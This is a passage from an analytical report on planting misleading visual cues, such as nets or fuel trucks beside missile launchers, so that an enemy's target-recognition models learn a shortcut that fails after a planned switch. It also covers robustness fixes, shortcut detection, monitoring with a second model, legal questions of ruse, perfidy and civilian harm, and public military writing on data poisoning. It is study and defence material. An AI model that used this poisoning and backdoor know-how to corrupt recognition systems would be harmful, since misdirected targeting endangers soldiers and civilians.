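The comparison used two tasks. One was telling water birds from land birds, where 5% of the training images had the wrong background for the bird. The other was telling blond hair from dark hair, where blond men were rare in the training images. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, followed by average accuracy.

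| Method | Birds: worst group / average | Hair: worst group / average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% / 98.1% | 46.9% / 95.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% / 93.3% | 81.1% / 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% / 93.5% | 88.9% / 92.9% |
| Last layer retrained | 92.9% / 94.2% | 88.3% / 91.3% |

Last-layer retraining can help even when the training set contains no exceptions to the cue. When Kirichenko and colleagues removed every bird on a mismatched background from the training set, the network scored only 38.4% on its worst group. It still scored 94% on the same kinds of bird against plain grey, so it had learned what the birds looked like. The network had already been trained on ImageNet, which probably helped.

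Images that stacked a digit with a small photograph of a car or truck were a harder case. When the digit always predicted the correct label, the researchers could not recover the vehicle features well from the trained network, but they could once the digit was wrong in 1% of images. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

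Kirichenko and colleagues retrained a model's last layer on 1.2 million images in minutes on one graphics processor. After a switch, engineers could therefore repair a model as soon as they had enough correctly labelled exceptions, provided its earlier layers had learned the vehicle's features.

The remedies need different things from the engineers:

| Remedy | List of suspected cues | Unpaired examples | Other needs |
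|---|---|---|---|
| Training on segmented vehicles | No, but the cue must lie outside the vehicle's outline | No | Outlines in training and use |
| Clutter swapping | No, with the same limit | No | Outlines in training, spare scenery |
| Contrastive feature alignment | No, with the same limit | No | Outlines in training |
| Causal regularisation | No | No, but untested on changed clutter | A second network |
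| Group DRO | Yes, for every training image | Yes | – |
| Just Train Twice | Only to tune the method | Yes | – |
| Retraining the last layer | Yes, for a small balanced set | Yes, real or pasted | A network that has learned the vehicle |

The methods that need no unpaired examples mostly fail to detect nets and other covers. Rebalancing can correct for a net, but engineers need pictures of launchers without the net and, ideally, of decoys under it.

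### Finding a cue that nobody has listed

Searches for an unknown cue often begin with a model's mistakes. The images that the first network in *Just Train Twice* misclassifies make a useful shortlist, because many of them should be exceptions to the usual pairing of cue and label. Analysts could look for what these images have in common, though the shortlist would also include wrongly labelled images.

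Another approach is to divide the images by place or month and keep only the features whose link to the label stays the same. Liu and colleagues give the condition as:

P(Y | Φ(X), E = e₁) = P(Y | Φ(X), E = e₂)

Y is the label, Φ(X) is the features the model takes from image X, and e₁ and e₂ are two settings. The condition rules out local soil or a single unit's habits as cues. But if the force puts nets on its launchers everywhere and in every month, the net satisfies the equation as well as the launcher's shape does.

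Results from 2025 and 2026 are encouraging mainly for cases where a model has already failed. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* started from GPT-4o's wrong answers, and the study of the robot at the bookshelf started from the robot's failed attempts. If a planted cue is strictly paired with a target, the model may produce no failures for such methods to study before the switch.

Shaya's 2026 background-only test does not require failures, and it revealed the shortcut in ATRNet-STAR without anyone having to specify it beforehand. However, it shows only that the useful information lies outside the blanked square. Engineers would still have to work out whether the source was soil, tracks or a parked truck.

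Liu and colleagues also describe many methods that try to separate an object's features from those of its surroundings. Researchers judge these methods mostly by their accuracy on new kinds of data, but that accuracy does not fully show whether the separation worked.

### Images that the enemy did not arrange

If the target and the planted cue appear together in every battlefield image, engineers have to get examples of one without the other from somewhere else. The National Academies call the risk of enemy influence an inherent trade-off of retraining on operational data.

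Simulation lets engineers control the ground, the cover and the neighbouring vehicles. Geng and colleagues trained a network entirely on simulated radar images of ten military vehicles, and it reached 95% accuracy. They varied the contrast between vehicle and background to teach the network to ignore the background. Their public data set was small, with 806 training and 539 test images, and its simulated backgrounds looked clearly different from real ones.

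Simulation also requires a good computer model of the vehicle. According to Geng and colleagues, Yoo and Kim built theirs from drawings, photographs and video when they had no detailed blueprints. For an enemy launcher, photographs from parades or arms fairs might work, since the enemy probably did not arrange those with a recognition model in mind.

Captured equipment is better still, because engineers can park it anywhere, with or without a net, and know the correct label. They may need only a few images. Geng and colleagues reached 97.6% on MSTAR with 20 to 30 real radar images of each vehicle type, by calculating how each vehicle would look from nearby angles. That score is probably too high, because MSTAR's backgrounds are correlated with the vehicle types. A single captured launcher may also differ from the rest of its class, as the uneven results on the five unseen T-72s suggest.

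A second sensor helps if the cue does not appear in its data. A radar image taken at the same moment may show a launcher through a light net, and analysts could use it to check the label on the camera image. A fuel truck would appear in both images, so a second sensor does little against companion vehicles used as cues.

The force also can't arrange a scene for a camera it doesn't expect. Engineers could set aside images from unusual flight times or new satellites, along with pictures of launchers firing, when the net is off and the launch confirms the label. Even a few would help, because if the cue is right in only half of such images, the chance that ten independent ones contain no exception is 1 in 1,024. But if the force takes its nets off only to fire, a surprise flight would find few exceptions.

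### When the context is honest evidence

Launchers tend to have support vehicles nearby, and a model that doesn't use such evidence loses accuracy. On the standard split of ATRNet-STAR, Shaya's vehicle-only network scored 3.5 points lower than the one given the whole image. In the bird test, last-layer retraining lowered average accuracy by 3.9 points. Liu and colleagues point out that features of the surroundings can improve predictions even in new settings, so engineers should not automatically discard all of them.

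Whether to keep a cue depends on how likely a switch is. Suppose a model that follows the context is right 95% of the time before a full reversal and 5% after it, while a model that uses only the vehicle is right 80% of the time in both cases. If s is the probability that an image comes from after the switch, the context model's accuracy is:

95% − 90% × s

This falls below 80% when s exceeds one in six. If a mistake after the switch does ten times as much harm, because the force would save the switch for a major attack, the break-even value of s drops to about 2%. Engineers might reasonably keep the context in a model used for routine surveillance and remove it from one that guides weapons.

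They could also run both models and count how often the two disagree. With the same figures, and if the two kinds of error are independent, the models disagree on 23% of vehicles before the reversal and 77% after it. Fifty vehicles would normally be enough to notice the change, and they wouldn't need to be labeled. The National Academies recommend monitoring models in use for declining performance, and suggest testing the monitor with a simulated backdoor attack.

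This monitor works only if the second model does not use the planted cue. If the cue is a parked truck, cropping it out of the image is enough. If the cue is a net, the second model would need to learn from simulated images, images of captured launchers or pictures taken before the pairing began.

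## What does planting cost, is it lawful, and has any military done it?

The main drawback of a planted cue is that it accurately marks real targets until the switch. If real launchers always stand under nets beside fuel trucks, an enemy whose model has learned this pattern will find launchers more easily than before. International law permits most of the plan, but a force that used civilian vehicles or buildings as cues would put civilians in danger. No public evidence shows that any military has tried the plan.

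### The price of an accurate cue

The ideal learner described earlier allows a rough estimate of what a force loses and gains by planting a cue. The learner recognises 80% of launchers without a planted cue, 95% once it has learned one, and 5% after a full reversal. In every 100 sightings, the force therefore exposes 15 more launchers during the pairing and hides 75 more after the switch than it would have without the plan, so one sighting after the switch makes up for five before it.

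On those figures, the force gains more than it loses. In the toy model with a 26-week retraining window, a corrected model arrives 9 to 17 weeks after the reversal, so the force would at least break even if the enemy had used the cue for no more than 45 to 85 weeks beforehand. If the enemy's pictures are sharp enough to identify 99% of launchers without the cue, the cue can hardly help it, and the force loses almost nothing before the reversal.

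But human analysts will also learn an accurate cue, and they can stop using it within a day of the switch. An enemy with attentive analysts and a model that ignores the net would find more launchers for months before the switch and lose almost nothing afterwards. The cue also helps more with searching a large area than with identifying a vehicle already found. Researchers searched for Chinese missile sites by counting the equipment near each candidate, and a force that keeps its support vehicles beside its launchers makes this kind of search easier.

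Keeping launchers in view of the enemy may lose more of them than making the enemy better at recognising them. In the toy model, the enemy gains 250 pictures of launchers a week, or 6,500 in 26 weeks. If each sighting yields ten pictures, that makes 650 sightings. If the enemy destroys a launcher after one in every 100 sightings in which it recognises one, the force loses 5.2 launchers when the enemy recognises 80% of them and 6.2 when it recognises 95%. These rates are invented, but under them the planted cue adds about one launcher to the losses, and the other five or so come from staying in view. If the force could otherwise have kept its launchers out of sight, planting the cue causes all six losses.

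Nobody shoots at the launchers in peacetime, so a force risks little by having them photographed. The years before a war are therefore the safest time to plant a cue, although the cue may not survive until the war starts.

### Crews, analysts and a model nobody can inspect

Launcher crews survive by moving often and using whatever cover the ground offers, and a parking rule takes away some of that choice. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) judges a deception by how much it costs the enemy compared with the side using it, and by how much room it gives that side to act. A pairing does badly on the second measure until the switch, because crews can go only where the nets and trucks can go. The fuel truck is also an extra target, and one strike could destroy both it and the launcher.

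Commanders would have to decide whom to tell about the plan. Crews who don't know why they must always park beside a truck will probably skip it when they are tired or in a hurry, and the earlier estimates show how much such lapses can lengthen the wait. If the crews do know, any prisoner or captured order could reveal the plan, and the enemy's engineers would then know which cue to remove.

An analyst could also notice the pattern by counting. If the net were unrelated to the class of vehicle and matched it half the time by chance, the probability of a match in all 20 of 20 independent sightings would be about one in a million. Anyone who tabulates the sightings would therefore notice a strict pairing. But it may not look like deception, because armies have standard layouts and habits, such as the layout of the Chinese missile sites. An analyst might note the regularity and start using it.

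An analyst who did suspect a deception could use it against the force. When launchers all over the front leave their nets in the same week, the change is a warning that something is about to happen, and the force would have no way to test that warning or turn it off.

The force also cannot tell before the switch whether the model has learned the cue, whereas someone wearing a pattern meant to hide people from cameras can observe whether it works. Strikes on decoys are weak evidence, because a person may have chosen the target, and any trial that puts a decoy under a net gives the enemy a picture that contradicts the pairing.

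### RAND's objections to attacks on military AI

Many attacks on image recognition work on a computer but fail outdoors. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study from the American research organisation RAND, examined attempts to hide objects from military models. It concluded that such attacks threaten the US Department of Defense less than academic papers imply.

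Their main field test used adversarial patches, which are printed patterns designed to confuse a particular model. A drone filmed a Jeep, with and without patches, from heights of up to 400 feet as it drove around a site in high desert. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew everything about the three detection models. In a digital test, the patches cut detection almost to zero. On the real Jeep, they disrupted detection only below about 100 feet, because the camera could not resolve the pattern from higher up. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch would have to be at least as big as a football field to work at realistic military distances.

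This objection mostly doesn't apply to planted cues. An attacker designs a patch in advance and hopes that it will still work with the enemy's camera, distance and angle. A model learns a planted cue from the enemy's own pictures, so it can only learn cues that the enemy's cameras can resolve, such as a net about as large as the launcher beneath it. The objection does apply if the enemy trains on one kind of imagery and attacks with another, since a net that is distinctive in satellite images may look different from a drone 50 metres away.

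Zhang and colleagues also list what an attacker needs to know. They tested different levels of knowledge on a small classifier of everyday pictures that was 73% accurate. An attacker with a complete copy of the model reduced its accuracy to 8%. An attacker who had to guess the model's design and collect separate training pictures still reduced it to 18%. A planter doesn't need a copy of the model, but does need to know how the enemy labels decoys, how long it keeps old pictures and when it retrains, which a planter could not learn by building a substitute model.

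The study considers a defence in which the defender splits its training data into parts, trains a model on each, and switches to a fresh model if someone steals the one in use. This would be useless against a planted cue, because every part would contain the same pairing. The defence also left models weaker against ordinary attacks. Models trained on a third of the data fell to between 10% and 12% accuracy under the attack that left the full model at 18%.

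Video makes a vehicle harder to hide. Zhang and colleagues calculate that even an attack with a 99% success rate would let the model identify a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, or every 100 frames at 30 frames a second. The calculation suits a patch, which may fail whenever the angle or the light changes. A bare launcher lacks its net in every frame, so a model that depends on the net would tend to repeat the same mistake. Still, recognising the launcher in a single frame could be enough to reveal it.

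The objection about repair applies in full. In simulated radar images, the researchers put a bright metal reflector on each vehicle, and the detector's mean average precision fell from 57% to 32%. After they retrained it on images with reflectors, it recovered to 56%. They expect a fix to take days or weeks to develop and the software update to take hours, but they call the time needed to notice an attack "highly variable". A planted cue might gain time by going unnoticed for longer, because a launcher parked in the open is not conspicuous the way a reflector is.

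The strongest objection to planting is that ordinary deception is often cheaper and works better. Zhang and colleagues point out that a transmitter that can put false objects into a radar image could deceive people as well as models, so there would be little reason to target only the model. Similarly, a force with enough nets for all its launchers could try to hide them from people and models alike. Planting a cue makes sense only if the enemy will photograph the launchers anyway.

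The study covers hiding and leaves decoys to later research. Its sceptical conclusions therefore apply only to hiding, which already looked like the weaker half of the plan because experiments on detectors suggest that creating a false target is easier than making a real one disappear.

### Ruses and perfidy

The law of armed conflict allows an army to mislead its enemy about where its weapons are. The central text is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Article 37 permits ruses, including camouflage and decoys. It prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means leading the enemy to believe that the law protects someone or something, while intending to betray that belief. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts both rules.

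Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, applies these rules to measures against military AI and treats most such measures as lawful ruses. His examples include a spam filter mistrained by messages its opponents chose to send, which is similar to a target recognition model mistrained by vehicles its opponents chose to display. On this reading, a force may lawfully cover its launchers with nets and leave its decoys uncovered, and may later do the opposite.

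Planting misleading context could count as perfidy if it makes the model mistake a weapon for something the law protects. For example, if the enemy's training pictures show launchers only under nets and ambulances only in the open, the model might label a launcher "ambulance" once its net comes off. Kwik thinks nobody can betray the confidence of a machine, because it only executes its program. He thinks the argument that this is perfidy is stronger if a human operator calls off a strike because of the label.

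A force that plants misleading data may never learn which label the enemy's model applies. Kwik's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Articles of War, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of soldiers whose sunglasses make an enemy tank's software classify them as Red Cross staff. Their own side knows only that the tank does not fire. The article leaves open whether that ignorance matters legally, and White, Kwik and Velenczei's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026) continues the debate. The legal question is simpler if a force uses the red cross itself as a cue, for example by painting it on the trucks beside its launchers. That misuses the emblem whatever the model learns, and inflicting harm through such misuse is a war crime.

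### Who answers for a strike on a civilian truck?

A cue that also occurs in civilian life endangers civilians. If the truck beside each launcher is a common commercial type, the enemy's model may learn to associate that type with launchers. Suppose an area contains 100 launchers and 10,000 such trucks in civilian use. If the cue raises the model's false-alarm rate on those trucks from 0.1% to 1%, false alarms rise from 10 to 100, which equals the number of launchers.

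The size of the effect depends on the rest of the training data. A model trained on a lot of ordinary traffic should learn that most trucks are not near a launcher. Pictures from the front contain few civilian vehicles, so a model trained on them could be most dangerous when its owners use it over towns behind the front. No one has measured this in a military model.

Some of the deceiving force's duties do not depend on AI. Article 58 of the protocol requires each side, as far as feasible, to avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas and to protect civilians under its control from the dangers of military operations. Parking launchers beside civilian trucks or next to a school could breach that article even if no model learned the pairing. Doing so to deter attack would also be human shielding. A force that only wanted a distinctive background might not meet that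 definition, but it would still put those civilians in the same danger.

Whether the planter is also legally responsible for the enemy's strikes depends on who counts as the attacker. An attacker must distinguish civilians from military targets, refrain from attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm, and take precautions. These duties normally fall on the side that fires. The *Oslo Manual*, which a group of legal experts published in 2020, would shift them to someone who interferes with a weapon to direct it at chosen targets or at civilians. If the person interfering only foresees that the weapon will become indiscriminate, the manual appears to leave the attacker's duties with the weapon's user, though the interference may breach a more general duty of care.

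Kwik would go further and hold the interfering side to an attacker's duties whenever it could reasonably foresee the harm. He argues that civilians would otherwise lose protection, because the user often cannot detect the interference. By contrast, William Boothby, a former senior lawyer in the Royal Air Force, writes in *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (Articles of War, 2026) that a state would be hard to describe as an attacker if it turned a weapon away from its target without aiming it at anything else.

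A planter who draws fire onto a decoy in an empty field would not be an attacker under any of these views. A decoy in an inhabited village is different, because the planter chose the place and can foresee the damage.

A strike on a civilian truck is harder to classify legally. Kwik considers data poisoning less likely than other methods to count as an attack, because so much time passes between the tampering and the violence. He considers backdoors the most likely, because the attacker controls when the error occurs. A planted cue resembles a backdoor on the day of the switch. But the model could flag a farmer's truck months earlier, while the pairing is still in force, at a time and place the planter did not choose. The planter's responsibility for a resulting strike is much less clear, although the truck's driver may be at greater risk than anyone near a decoy.

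The side using the model keeps its obligations towards civilians in every case. Under the protocol, even the other side's violations do not release it from them. Kwik limits the user's duty to interference that it could foresee and identify. Tests that blank out or replace the background are public and cost little, so an army that had never run one would struggle to argue that it could not have known its model relied on trucks.

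### Planting a cue in peacetime

If peacetime is the cheapest time to plant a cue, much of the planting would happen before the law of armed conflict applies. Samuel White, a legal scholar in Singapore, argues in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that data poisoning is mainly a pre-war activity, and that harm during a later war does not bring the earlier act under wartime rules.

Other rules restrict peacetime sabotage, but only loosely. In Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, Gary Corn and Eric Jensen think cyber operations to corrupt China's training data are unlikely to amount to a use of force. Such operations could still be unlawful intervention if they coerced China in matters that are its own to decide. A state that parks its launchers under nets on its own territory does not enter anyone's computers, so it should be even less likely to break either rule.

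White suggests using the Martens Clause, an 1899 provision that protects people under humanitarian principles where treaties don't cover a situation. He wants states to consider, before a war, whether corrupted data will foreseeably harm civilians. That would count against using a civilian truck as a cue but would matter little for a military net. White acknowledges that, on the orthodox view, the clause is also part of the law of armed conflict, in which case it would not help in peacetime either.

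### What militaries have written and done

The clearest public statements of intent come from China. According to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, the newspaper PLA Daily has described attacks on an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power. The attacks on data, called "counter-data" operations, include slipping corrupted examples into the enemy's data and using coatings and emitters to make one vehicle resemble another to cameras, radar and heat sensors. A 2024 study by Chinese military researchers lists data pollution and backdoors among its techniques.

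A planted cue would combine the two ideas by using vehicles' appearance to corrupt the training data. Defense One reports no Chinese author who proposes this. The two can also be done separately, since changing a vehicle's signature can mislead a finished model without affecting the next model's training, and corrupted examples can enter a database through a computer network.

The article also describes an exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. The Blue side fired on what it took to be the Red side's artillery and appeared to destroy it. When Blue began to move its guns, the controllers stopped the action and announced that more than half of Blue's firing units had already been destroyed. The Red commander explained that he had set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting had mistaken these for real, and Blue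 had revealed its own positions by firing at them.

This was deception at the moment of attack, and nothing in the account indicates that Red had tampered with the images used to train Blue's software. The account also doesn't show how much the software mattered, since the same decoys might have fooled officers working without it. The Chinese air force has also trained crews to tell real targets from fake ones. One of its drone regiments added both to its drills in August 2023.

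Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues for poisoning enemy models in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, 2025). He proposes covert operations to corrupt the data used to train reconnaissance and targeting systems, including models that recognise military vehicles. He expects the most success from an engineer on the inside, and mentions that corrupted data could be combined with camouflage and decoys. He warns that if a corrupted system killed civilians, the enemy might blame the United States. His article is evidence that officers are discussing the idea, but not that the United States has adopted it.

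*The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) argues more broadly that AI analysis of large amounts of data makes data corruption a possible military strategy. It notes that the US military has used the Maven system for targeting decisions in the conflict with Iran. Such use explains why a military might want to corrupt an enemy's data, but does not show that any has done so.

Experience in Ukraine provides better evidence for deceiving people than for deceiving models. Maurin served in a command post at Pokrovsk, where in January 2025 he made a false radio call for help from a trench when it was unclear which side held it. Within two minutes, a drone camera showed two soldiers coming out of a bunker to check, along with an unarmed person who was apparently their prisoner. This revealed that Russian troops held the trench. Maurin wants to deceive automated targeting in a similar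 way, but he calls the effect on classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result".

He has since founded a company that makes decoys, so he had a commercial reason to claim more. He also expects a new imitation to work best when the enemy first encounters it, because a system trained on confirmed examples will label a known fake correctly. Ordinary decoys become less effective in this way, whereas a planted cue would work only if the enemy collected those confirmed examples and learned the wrong thing from them.

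*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, describes four prominent poisoning cases, none of them military: a Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted, manipulation of Wikipedia and of a large image collection, a Russian-linked network of websites, and a research study on doses of a blood-thinning drug. Hershkovitz warns that poisoning could affect military targeting, but none of the cases involves a target recognition model.

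The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Before the switch, a pairing would look like an army's normal parking habits. Afterward, the deceiving side would have reason to keep a useful method secret, and the deceived side would have little reason to announce that its model had relied on nets to recognize targets.
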